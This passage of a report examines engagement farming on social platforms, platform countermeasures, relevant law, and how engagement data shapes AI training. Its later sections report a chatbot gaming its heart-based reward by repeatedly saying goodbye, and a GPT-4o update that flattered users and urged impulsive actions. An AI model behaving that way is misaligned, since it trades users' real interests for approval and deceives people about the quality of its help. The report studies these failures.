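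The two accounts overlap, because low perplexity is one of the artefacts, but they differ on whether a preference for predictable text comes from how these models learn or from their training examples. The reversal in Contriever doesn't show which is right, because Wang and colleagues also expect training for search to make perplexity matter. But Xion and Nejdl found that training on other collections of human text shifted preferences in different directions, which is hard to explain if training for search is enough to produce the preference. The training-data account currently has better support, although fluency and word choice are unlikely to be the only artefacts. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between perplexity and relevance scores was never stronger than −0.033.

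The cause of the bias affects how to correct it. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of perplexity and subtract it when the model ranks documents. Huang and colleagues either choose training examples so that relevant and irrelevant passages are equally fluent, or remove the part of the model's representation that carries the artefacts. Both approaches reduced the bias in search.

These findings about search may not hold for social feeds. A search model mainly compares two pieces of text, whereas a feed also uses the viewer's history, the post's early reactions and the account that posted it. Zhou and colleagues studied recommendation, but they used product descriptions and removed those under 20 words from the training data, while a birthday picture on a feed may have a six-word caption. If the training-data explanation is right, a feed trained on clicks would learn whatever clicked posts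 have in common, which on Facebook might be images of sad old people and cake. That would favour engagement farms whether or not AI made their posts.

### When a language model ranks the posts

A language model can evaluate a post's content before anyone has reacted, so a farm would gain less from a few early likes. It could also detect when half the commenters are calling the post fake. But these benefits depend on what the platform uses the model for. X's ranking model derives from Grok, yet the published weights still apply to predicted likes, replies and other reactions.

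Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, tested direct judgment with 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users. Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT repeatedly chose ten posts from sets of 100, under six instructions. Given only the text, the models favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Under a neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they chose than among those they did not choose.

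These preferences might lower the ranking of birthday pictures and raise that of invented war news, though the study didn't compare AI-made posts with human ones. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which language models overrated AI-generated text when judging it, so replacing an engagement formula with a chatbot could introduce a new source bias.

Engagement can influence language models too. When Pagan and colleagues showed the models each post's likes and reposts, the average number of likes on the posts they chose rose from 2.8 to 7.8. Fake likes could therefore still influence the ranking. A platform can avoid this by hiding the counts from the model, but then it loses any information the real likes provide about the post.

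The instruction also matters. Content and author characteristics explained about 3.5 times as much of the models' choices when the researchers asked for "controversial" posts as when they asked for "popular" ones. The platform still has to decide what counts as a good post, just as it now has to decide how much weight to give a reply.

### What other signals cost and what they gain

Platforms can check engagement against surveys, controls such as "not interested", predictions of quality, and reactions to posts chosen partly at random. Much of the public evidence on these signals comes from leaked Facebook documents and companies' own accounts, which Cunningham and colleagues collected. The main tests had these results:

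| Change | Engagement or retention | Quality or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts (2020) | Not given | 12% fewer views of misinformation in 15 days |
| Facebook used predicted dislikes in ranking (2022) | Not given | "Worth your time" scores up 3.3%, viral inflammatory posts down 8% to 10% |
| Facebook removed some quality terms for one group of users | Views up about 0.4% after a month, activity lower after two years | Not given |
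| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, above the comparison group after three months | Not given |

**Surveys** are the most direct way to identify viewers who regret the time they spent, but few people see one. Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. Averaged over thousands of viewers, such weak predictions may still separate good posts from bad ones, unless viewers share the same mistake. If they all think the carver is real, they will approve of the post in a survey for the same mistaken reason they liked it.

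Survey wording also matters. People seldom choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low standard. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention (how often people keep coming back), but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

**"Not interested" controls** take one tap and send feedback directly to the recommender. At most of the platforms, however, fewer than 10% of users used any control other than following accounts. One platform raised participation by up to ten times with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. Coordinated accounts can also abuse the controls by reporting or hiding a rival's posts, so some platforms limit how much each person's negative feedback can count.

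**Quality predictions** have the best evidence of a delayed benefit. Facebook's experiment removed several kinds of quality term, and the largest effects came from removing those against clickbait and "ad farms", which resemble engagement farms. Users without these protections were more active at first but less active two years later. Platforms often judge changes after two weeks, which would have led to the wrong conclusion here. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reports that showing less potentially objectionable content on a large video service raised engagement by up to 2%.

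A quality score has to measure something that distinguishes farmed posts from others. Some platforms treat engagement from a diverse audience as a good sign, and a Facebook study found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be better. This signal would do little against farmed birthday pictures, because people of every party leave birthday wishes on them.

**Exploration slots** are places in the feed that a platform reserves for posts it knows little about. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes each recommendation as a chance both to use what the system knows and to learn something new. Suppose viewers like 5% of the posts the model picks and 3% of the untested ones. Giving one place in twenty to untested posts lowers the average from 5% to 4.9%, a 2% loss of likes. The benefit comes later, if the platform finds good posts that its model would have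 missed.

Farms can use these slots too. If 40% of uploads are synthetic, slots filled at random from all uploads will be about 40% synthetic, even if synthetic posts make up only 10% of the rest of the feed. Similarly, CoSimRec found that more varied lists increased the attackers' exposure on average. Choosing a creator at random and then one of that creator's posts would stop a farm from gaining slots by publishing more, although the farm could still gain them by opening more accounts.

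Random slots also let a platform check for source bias. The recommender doesn't choose who sees the posts in these slots, so the platform can compare responses to AI and human text on equal terms. If the two do equally well there but the AI text ranks higher in the ordinary feed, the recommender favours it for some reason other than what viewers like.

These changes probably won't move overall satisfaction much. Facebook's large 2018 change to favour "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Answers to a narrower question, such as whether people saw too many fake pictures this week, are more likely to show an improvement.

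## Choosing countermeasures and checking that they work

A platform can act against an engagement farm in five ways. It can stop paying the farm, label its posts, let users filter them out, show them to fewer people, or remove its accounts.

| Measure | What the farm loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payment | Income from the platform | Reach, followers and outside income |
| Label posts | The trust of viewers it had fooled | Reach and payments |
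| Let users filter | Viewers who opt out | Everyone else |
| Lower reach | Views from strangers, and any income from them | Its existing followers |
| Remove accounts | Followers, account history and a place in payment programmes | Its prompts, files and spare accounts |

Ending creator payments may close a farm that depends on them, but a farm that earns advertising income on its own website can continue. Reducing reach hurts both because both need views. Reduced reach is also the measure that a wrongly penalized creator is least likely to notice.

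### Stopping payment

In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who solicited engagement three or more times would lose their place in revenue sharing and be referred for possible suspension (Hutchinson, *X updates its engagement bait detection*, 2026). His example was "I'll follow everyone who replies". The limit of three protects someone who does it once. But the birthday picture's caption about the neglected grandmother prompts replies without requesting them.

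YouTube's *Spam Policy*, by contrast, allows creators to ask for likes, comments and subscriptions, but prohibits them from offering rewards for these or posting streams of trivial polls ("Click the heart if you like food").

X also redirects payments. If someone reposts another person's video with a new watermark or introduction, the original uploader gets the paid impressions. Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle. Redirecting the money removes the profit from copying, but it doesn't work against newly generated pictures, which have no original uploader.

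YouTube's payment rules cover more of what farms do with AI. In 2025 YouTube widened its ban on earning from "repetitive" content to "inauthentic" content, which it called a minor update, according to an NPR story published by MPR News. In July 2026, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), it specified three kinds of video that cannot earn advertising revenue if a channel uploads them in quantity: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects. Other AI videos can still earn money, as McClure explains in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (2026).

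The emotional manipulation category would cover the birthday picture better than X's rule does. But applying it requires more judgment, because a sincere charity appeal might look manipulative to a reviewer.

Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that some human creators who make videos without showing their faces say YouTube's campaign already penalizes them. A person who reads her own script over stock footage can look much like an automated channel. A rule that relied on visible faces would flag her and miss the "ghost creators" whom farms hire to read scripts on camera.

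### Labels and filters

A label can help a viewer realize that the wood-carver she admires in a picture doesn't exist. If she still likes the picture, her like is better evidence of what she wants to see. According to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026), TikTok requires visible labels on AI-made visuals and audio that depict realistic people or scenes, but exempts AI-written scripts and captions.

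Platforms miss many posts that should have labels. Suppose 40 of every 100 posts in a feed are synthetic and the platform labels 61% of those, the rate in the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. About 76 posts then have no label, and 16 of them are synthetic. A viewer who assumes that unlabeled posts are real will be wrong about one time in five.

Invisible watermarks can help identify synthetic images. Meta's image generator adds one that still works after cropping, resizing or a screenshot, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026). But it identifies only images made with Meta's tool, and a farm can use another.

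Labels can also mislead viewers about human work. In 2024, Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Another problem is that many young children can't read labels. YouTube told Fortune (2026) that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

Filters go further than labels alone by letting people see less of the labeled content without removing it for those who enjoy it. In late 2025, Pinterest added settings for seeing less AI content on chosen subjects, and TikTok added a slider for AI content to its topic controls.

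Filters that let users hide synthetic posts are likely to have a small effect on the whole platform, because few people use them. If 8% of users turned on a filter that removed 70% of the synthetic posts from their feeds, total views of synthetic posts would fall by only 5.6%.

Filters also discourage disclosure, because a creator who discloses the use of AI loses the viewers who opted out, while a farm that hides it keeps them until the platform detects its posts. People who dislike synthetic posts also stop tapping "not interested" once the posts are filtered out, and a recommender could interpret the drop in these taps as growing approval.

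### Lowering reach

Since July 2026, Snapchat has not recommended "wholly AI-generated" videos on Spotlight, its short-video feed. Videos that people edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools can still be recommended and carry an indicator. Snap acknowledges in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* that "No detection system is perfect".

This rule would not be a good test for farming even with a perfect detector. It would exclude from recommendations an animator who spends three weeks on an AI film, while a farm might avoid exclusion by adding a few seconds of camera footage.

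Snapchat had loosened its payment rules three months earlier. Duong (2026) noted in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* that the company had deleted a ban on paying for "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" and the only mention of AI tools among the grounds for refusing payment. Farms could therefore face a stricter rule on reach and a looser one on payment.

LinkedIn instead tries to judge quality. According to Hutchinson's *LinkedIn exec offers insight into the battle against AI slop* (2026), the company defines slop as generic or repetitive posts that add no real insight. A team made up largely of former journalists and social media specialists helps train its model to recognize useful posts. A post that the model flags as low-quality AI content is less likely to reach people beyond the author's direct connections, according to CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting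 tired of your AI-written posts* (2026). This approach leaves room for people who use AI carefully, but it can penalize people who write clichés without AI.

Users can also press a "Seems like AI slop" button, which LinkedIn introduced on July 30, 2026. Rivals could abuse it, and LinkedIn doesn't disclose how much reports affect a post's reach, according to TechCentral.ie. The company says it has safeguards against abusive reports and is adding a notice to authors' statistics when members flag their posts. The notice gives honest authors a chance to spot a mistake, but it also shows farms which of their variants people recognized.

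In November 2026, LinkedIn acted against AI-generated comments. It places suspected ones lower in the default order and notifies post authors only of comments it rates as high-quality. Hutchinson reported in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (2026) that views of "slop comments" fell by more than 20% in tests.

A cut of that size could have a larger effect on a reply loop. In the earlier example, 20 automated comments grew to 50 and drew 15 human ones, because each automated comment led to 0.3 human comments and each human comment drew two automated replies. If 20% fewer views reduce the 0.3 to 0.24, the totals become:

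automated comments = 20 ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.24) ≈ 38

human comments = 0.24 × 38 ≈ 9

The number of people drawn into the thread falls by almost 40%. Limiting notifications could reduce it further, because people often return to a thread when they learn that someone has replied.

Instagram has taken the opposite position on AI content. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said in October 2026, "We do not throttle the reach of AI content just for being AI content" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*). He wants ranking to connect people with what they like, regardless of who or what made it, though he acknowledged that it makes mistakes.

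Mosseri's principle is sound within limits, since many people enjoy synthetic content. A platform can accept it and still lower the reach of an account that publishes two hundred near-copies a month. This penalty would be based on the account's behaviour, so it would spare the animator and also catch farms that use human presenters.

### Removing whole networks

Removing an account costs a farm most when it happens early. Suppose an account needs a month to build an audience and then earns a steady income. The farm earns for 11 months out of 12 if the platform removes the account after a year, but for only half the time if the platform removes it after two months. A farm with spare accounts can switch to one that already has an audience and lose almost no income, so platforms try to remove whole networks together.

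Google researchers describe a system for doing this at "a major Online Video Platform", presumably YouTube. It has three parts:

1. A detector of related accounts groups channels that appear to be under common direction.
2. A classifier checks whether the group's videos fit known patterns of synthetic spam.
3. Language models help the system recognize new kinds of spam. The researchers adapt them with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model, and with software that searches for better instructions.

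The system looks for groups of accounts because a farm can easily vary its videos but has more trouble making its accounts look unrelated. Requiring both a link between accounts and a pattern of synthetic spam should protect unrelated creators who use the same template and media companies that run several channels. A company with several honest AI-made children's channels would still risk being wrongly flagged.

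Google's research site has two versions of the abstract for *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. One is by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), and the other, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), has one fewer author.

| | Four-author version | Three-author version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify and terminate clusters | Identify and triage clusters |
| Main result | 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels terminated in six months | False-positive rate below 0.05% among 16,250 weekly candidate channels |
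| Review time saved | About 83 hours | More than 1,100 hours a week |
| Effect on staff work | Half as many human reviews | 74% of triage automated, investigations up to 50% faster |

The termination figures work out to about 5,000 channels a week and an average of 2.6 per cluster, far fewer than in the networks traced by outside investigators. The three-author version omits the termination figures, and neither abstract explains the difference. Both sets of figures could be true, since one describes removals and the other an evaluation, but the count of 130,000 is less reliable than a figure that appeared in both versions.

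Even if nearly all the candidates were genuine channels, a false-positive rate below 0.05% would mean that the number of wrong flags was at most:

16,250 × 0.0005 ≈ 8 channels a week

That is about 420 a year. It is a good result if it holds, but the false-positive rate doesn't measure how many farms the system misses, and it would be zero for a system that flagged nothing.

The rate also doesn't show how often a flag is right. If only 100 candidates belonged to farms and the system caught 80 of them, the eight mistakes would be one in every 11 flags. If 8,000 belonged to farms and the system caught 6,400, about four of the 6,404 flags would be wrong.

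The 16,250 channels were also candidates that had already been selected from the rest of the platform. Running the system on every channel could produce far more mistakes: at the same rate, 100 million genuine channels would yield up to 50,000 wrong flags. The result also depends on who decided which channels were genuine. If reviewers mistook faceless narrators for spammers, the evaluation would have counted wrong flags on those narrators' channels as correct. Figures on appeals could reveal such errors, but neither abstract gives any.

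### A sound test

To find out whether a countermeasure works, a platform should measure the exposure share of farmed posts (their share of everything people see). It can draw a random sample of views and have trained reviewers classify the posts. The reviewers should use one definition throughout and shouldn't know which users were subject to the countermeasure. They also shouldn't rely on the detector that enforces it, since the results would then leave out any farmed post the detector misses.

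An untreated group shows what would have happened without the countermeasure. For example, a platform could apply a new ranking penalty in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users and leave another group's feeds unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the penalty | 12% | 7% |
| Users without it | 12% | 10% |

The drop was five percentage points with the penalty and two without it, so the penalty's effect was about three points. The drop without the penalty may have happened because some farms moved to another platform. A simple before-and-after comparison would include that drop and overstate the penalty's effect by two points. If each group had 2,000 users and reviewers checked one random view per user, the margin of error on the final difference would be about 1.7 points.

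The untreated group may also benefit if farms close after losing most of their audience, and the comparison would then understate the penalty's effect. Testing the penalty in some countries or languages before others would reduce this problem, because many farms write for one country or language.

A payment rule needs a different test design because it affects farms directly rather than users. The platform could first apply the rule to a random half of suspected networks. It should assign whole networks rather than individual accounts, because one operator might otherwise have accounts in both halves and move work to those the rule doesn't cover. To test account removals, the platform could hide a network from most users but leave it visible to a small random group for a few weeks. It shouldn't do this with scams or dangerous posts.

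Replacement accounts can undo a removal. If a network had a million views a week and, a month after its removal, the operator's new accounts get 600,000 a week, the removal has cut that operator's weekly views by 40%. Investigators can look for replacements by comparing scripts, links and, if they work for the platform, devices and bank details. Other farms may also fill the space left in people's feeds, so exposure share should remain the main measure.

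Appeals reveal some mistaken removals but not the error rate, because some innocent owners give up and some guilty ones appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 accounts, 50 owners appeal and 10 succeed. The platform could report that it reversed only 1% of removals, while a critic could point out that 20% of appeals succeeded. A fresh review of 300 randomly chosen removals would give a better estimate. If it found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number checked).

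Outside researchers should be able to repeat the measurement. A platform could give them the sampled posts and the reviewers' instructions, or let them draw a new sample under privacy rules. Audits using several test accounts or volunteers' feeds would provide a separate but less precise check.

### How the announced results compare

In November 2025, Kapwing published a list of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels on YouTube. By early 2026, 11 of them had disappeared and five more had no videos left, according to Net Influencer. These 16 channels had about 35 million subscribers in total and included the two largest on the list, one devoted to the cartoon *Dragon Ball* and the other to quizzes about Jesus.

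YouTube took down 11 of the 16 flagged channels under its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams, and suspended another from its payment programme, a spokesperson told Roth (2026) for *YouTube’s top AI slop channels are disappearing*. Owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest. Gupta and Constantin later wrongly credited YouTube with terminating all 16.

The 4.7 billion views often cited in this story accumulated over the channels' lifetimes, so we can't tell from them how many views the channels would have drawn the following month, or what people watched instead. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) found several AI slop channels still in its worldwide top 50, including Riki TV. YouTube published no exposure share before and after the removals, no comparison group and no count of replacements. Removing the channels surely stopped their old videos from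 spreading on those accounts, but the effect on YouTube's feed is unknown.

Later discoveries don't settle the question either. DFRLab described its network of war-news channels in March 2026, and Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, reported that invented stories about American states run by Democrats were drawing huge audiences in August. These reports show that farming continued, but there might have been more of it without the removals.

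*YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reports that in September YouTube acted against "ghost creator" accounts that Semafor had named earlier the same week. YouTube closed 20 channels, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). Journalists had already traced these accounts, so the closures give little indication of how many similar ones YouTube misses.

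LinkedIn announced that views of posts it classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40%. This is a better measure than a count of removed accounts because it tracks what people saw. But it depends on LinkedIn's own classifier, which the company was changing at the time. Suppose slop gets 1,000 views a month and the classifier detects 80% of them, so LinkedIn reports 800. If farms then change their style and the classifier detects only 48%, the reported total falls by 40%, to 480, even though people saw as much slop as before. The true drop could also be larger than 40% if the improved classifier was counting posts that the old one had missed.

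LinkedIn claimed 94% detection accuracy in early tests, but The Next Web pointed out that it gave no data on false positives. If slop made up 5% of the test posts, a program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate. TechSpot reported that LinkedIn hasn't disclosed whether the total amount of AI content is falling.

Reports on LinkedIn's new button differ on what was counted. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a number of people, while CNN gives a number of clicks. Either number shows that many users dislike what they see, but not that they correctly identified AI posts.

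LinkedIn's result for comments may be better evidence, because the company measured the 20% drop "in testing" before it released the change to everyone. That suggests it compared users who had the change with users who didn't. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, didn't give the sample size, error rate or length of the test.

| Announced result | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: 11 channels removed | Enforcement | Change in what viewers saw |
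| LinkedIn: 40% fewer views of slop posts | Views of posts its classifier flags | Check by a separate classifier |
| LinkedIn: over 20% fewer views of slop comments | The same, for comments in a test | Details of the comparison |
| X: 1.5 million stolen posts detected | Detections | Posts missed and wrongly flagged |
| Google researchers: under 0.05% false positives | Errors among selected channels | Farms missed and successful appeals |

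None of these five results shows that a countermeasure reduced engagement farming's share of exposure across a platform. LinkedIn's comment test comes closest, and LinkedIn could make it convincing by publishing a few numbers that it must already have.

### What the law requires

The clearest US rule concerns fake engagement. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans buying or selling "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, views or likes from bots and hijacked accounts. The ban applies if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

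The singer who paid a click farm to play his song would probably break this rule, but the page with the generated wood-carver would not, because real people liked the picture. Likes from an exchange group are harder to classify because they come from real people who are trading them.

Before the rule existed, the commission had already acted against this trade. In 2019 it settled with Devumi, which had sold fake followers and views, and with the company's owner. The settlement set a judgment of $2.5 million, which the commission agreed to suspend once the owner paid $250,000. In December 2025 the commission sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations of the new rule, but the letters were not findings that the companies had broken the law. Michael Smith received the heaviest punishment in this field, 18 months in prison for his streaming scheme, under ordinary fraud law.

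Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. It also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Gupta notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small businesses.

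A farm that publishes for money is using AI professionally, so the exemption for personal use wouldn't protect it. But the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles *existing* people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic, so a picture of a grandmother who never existed might not qualify. The Act also covers farms outside the EU if people in the EU see their posts, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator abroad would be difficult. The marking duty is easier to enforce because it falls on fewer, identifiable companies.

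The duty to mark AI-generated content under Article 50 of the EU AI Act may take time to have an effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market longer to comply, so unmarked output from an older tool may not yet be a violation. Article 50 had also applied for only four months by December 2026, which left authorities little time to investigate and decide a case.

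The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess *systemic risks* every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. Platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute, and how bots or other inauthentic use might make the harm worse. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Invented war news could easily fall under these duties, but harmless pictures of cakes probably don't, however many a farm publishes, unless it uses them to lead people to scams.

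The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over election risks, including coordinated manipulation of its recommender. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the company's switch to a recommender based on Grok. Neither step establishes a violation. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern engagement farming, but access to data affects whether outsiders can check a platform's claims to have reduced it.

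## Deciding which social data to use for training AI

Developers also use engagement data to train language models, so farmed likes can affect chatbots as well as feeds. The data can be used in either of the two main stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to give answers that people prefer, often by *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

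| Route | What engagement decides | What fake engagement could do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting text for pre-training | Which pages or posts the model learns from | Bring farmed posts into the collection |
| Turning upvotes into preference data | Which of two answers counts as better | Reverse their order |
| Collecting ratings of a chatbot | Which replies it learns to give | Reward replies that real users dislike |
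| Scoring a content generator by its clicks | What it learns to write | Teach it to write for bots |

### From forum votes to training data

The best-known case of selecting training text by votes is GPT-2, released in 2019. OpenAI built its training set from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), treating the votes as a sign that people had found a page worthwhile. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used a larger collection of this kind, which also supplied examples of good text for a filter that selected other web pages. Reddit votes therefore influenced the choice of pages that nobody on Reddit had voted on.

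Upvotes can also teach a model which answers to prefer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but one had more net votes. The researchers used the pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people preferred:

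probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the better answer 73%.

Reward models trained on votes from StackExchange outperformed those trained on votes from Reddit or Quora on all five groups of tests, using 800,000 pairs from each site. On RewardBench, one of the five, the StackExchange model scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board produced a score of 83.3, although the test covered far more than mathematics.

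Alibaba then used the method in its internal training. Scores on the company's own tests rose by 4.5 to 8 points for code, creative writing and following instructions, and by one to two points for mathematics and open questions. The researchers suggest collecting more votes from other forums and social media, but votes from a platform full of engagement farms would probably be much less useful than votes from a mathematics forum.

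### The "brain rot" study

A filter that selected popular posts would let through a farmed birthday picture with a five-word caption and thousands of reactions. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what training on short, popular posts does to a language model. They drew on a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no interactions. Each collection contained 1.22 million tokens.

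The researchers continued pre-training four models on junk posts, control posts or mixtures of the two. They then trained each model on the same 5,000 instruction-following examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the model whose reasoning declined most.

| Training data | Reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | Long documents (RULER) | Risk on harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
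| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model answered after being prompted to think step by step. RULER tests whether the model can find and combine information in a long text. For AdvBench, another model rated how risky the responses to harmful requests were, so a higher score is worse.

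With 20% junk, the results were almost the same as with control posts alone. The 0.9-point difference in reasoning is well within the margin of error of about 3.6 points for a 1,172-question test. With junk alone, reasoning fell 14.9 points below the control result, compared with 3.9 to 6.7 points for the other three models.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of ordinary web text and on randomly chosen Twitter posts. These tests let them divide the model's total decline into three steps.

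| Change in training data | Reasoning | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| From no further training to ordinary web text | −10.6 | −3.6 |
| From web text to random Twitter posts | +0.2 | −13.9 |
| From random posts to short, popular ones | −9.6 | −5.4 |
| Total | −20.0 | −22.9 |

About half of the decline in reasoning therefore occurred even with ordinary web text. Most of the decline on long documents occurred with Twitter posts of any kind, which is unsurprising because they are short. Selecting short, popular posts made both results worse, which matters most for a filter based on engagement. However, the figures may be noisy. Long posts that nobody had liked left the model better at reasoning than ordinary web text did (72.1 against 66.6), which is hard to explain.

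Popularity seemed to matter separately from length. Selecting posts by popularity alone produced a 16.6-point gap in reasoning between junk and control, compared with 10.0 points for length alone. Length had the larger effect on long documents and safety.

The safety results are harder to attribute to engagement. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by quality instead of popularity. Llama's risk score rose from 61.4 to 84.4 after training on the low-quality posts and to 83.8 after training on the high-quality ones, so filtering for quality would have prevented almost none of the increase.

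After training on junk, Llama got 501 questions wrong in the reasoning test, many of them because it skipped the reasoning, which it did in about three-quarters of these cases. Six rounds of revision with criticism from a stronger model brought skipped reasoning back to about its original level. Llama's criticism of its own answers also made it skip reasoning less often, but led to more wrong answers than no criticism at all.

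Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers increased instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less.

| Test | Gap from the original model after junk | Gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long documents | 22.9 | 9.0 |
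| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

More varied or better-targeted training might have closed these gaps, so the damage may not be permanent. The damage was smaller when each training step changed the model less. With steps a tenth as large, the difference between the junk and control models on long documents fell from 18.7 points to 4.3.

The study is not direct evidence about engagement farms. The posts date from 2021 to 2023, and nobody established that their engagement was fake or that AI wrote them. The four main models are small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the junk, and it lost about five points on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step prompting. They report no control result for that model, so the loss might have come from the extra training rather than the junk.

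### What chatbot ratings teach

Chatbot users can rate individual replies, much as social media users like posts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict heart reactions to replies from Meta's AI chatbot, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. People gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000.

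In a test with real users, three versions of the chatbot each answered at least a million prompts. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that ignored them, or about 1.28 per 1,000 replies instead of 1, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version that gave hearts a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

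The chatbot also learned a kind of engagement bait. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the most heavily trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

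OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot too quick to flatter and agree with people, a fault known as *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

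OpenAI's GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. It had first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

OpenAI did not attribute the failure to bots, and sincere ratings are enough to explain it. People may enjoy praise at the time and later regret the advice that came with it, so removing fake accounts would not have solved the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because it had done well in tests with users. Those tests had much the same weakness as the training signal, since both relied on people's immediate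 reactions.

### Generators that learn from engagement

A developer can also use engagement to train a model to write posts or advertisements. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) traces the use of predicted click rates as a reward for ad generators back to 2019. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learns to write advertisements that get more clicks than human-written ones for the same product.

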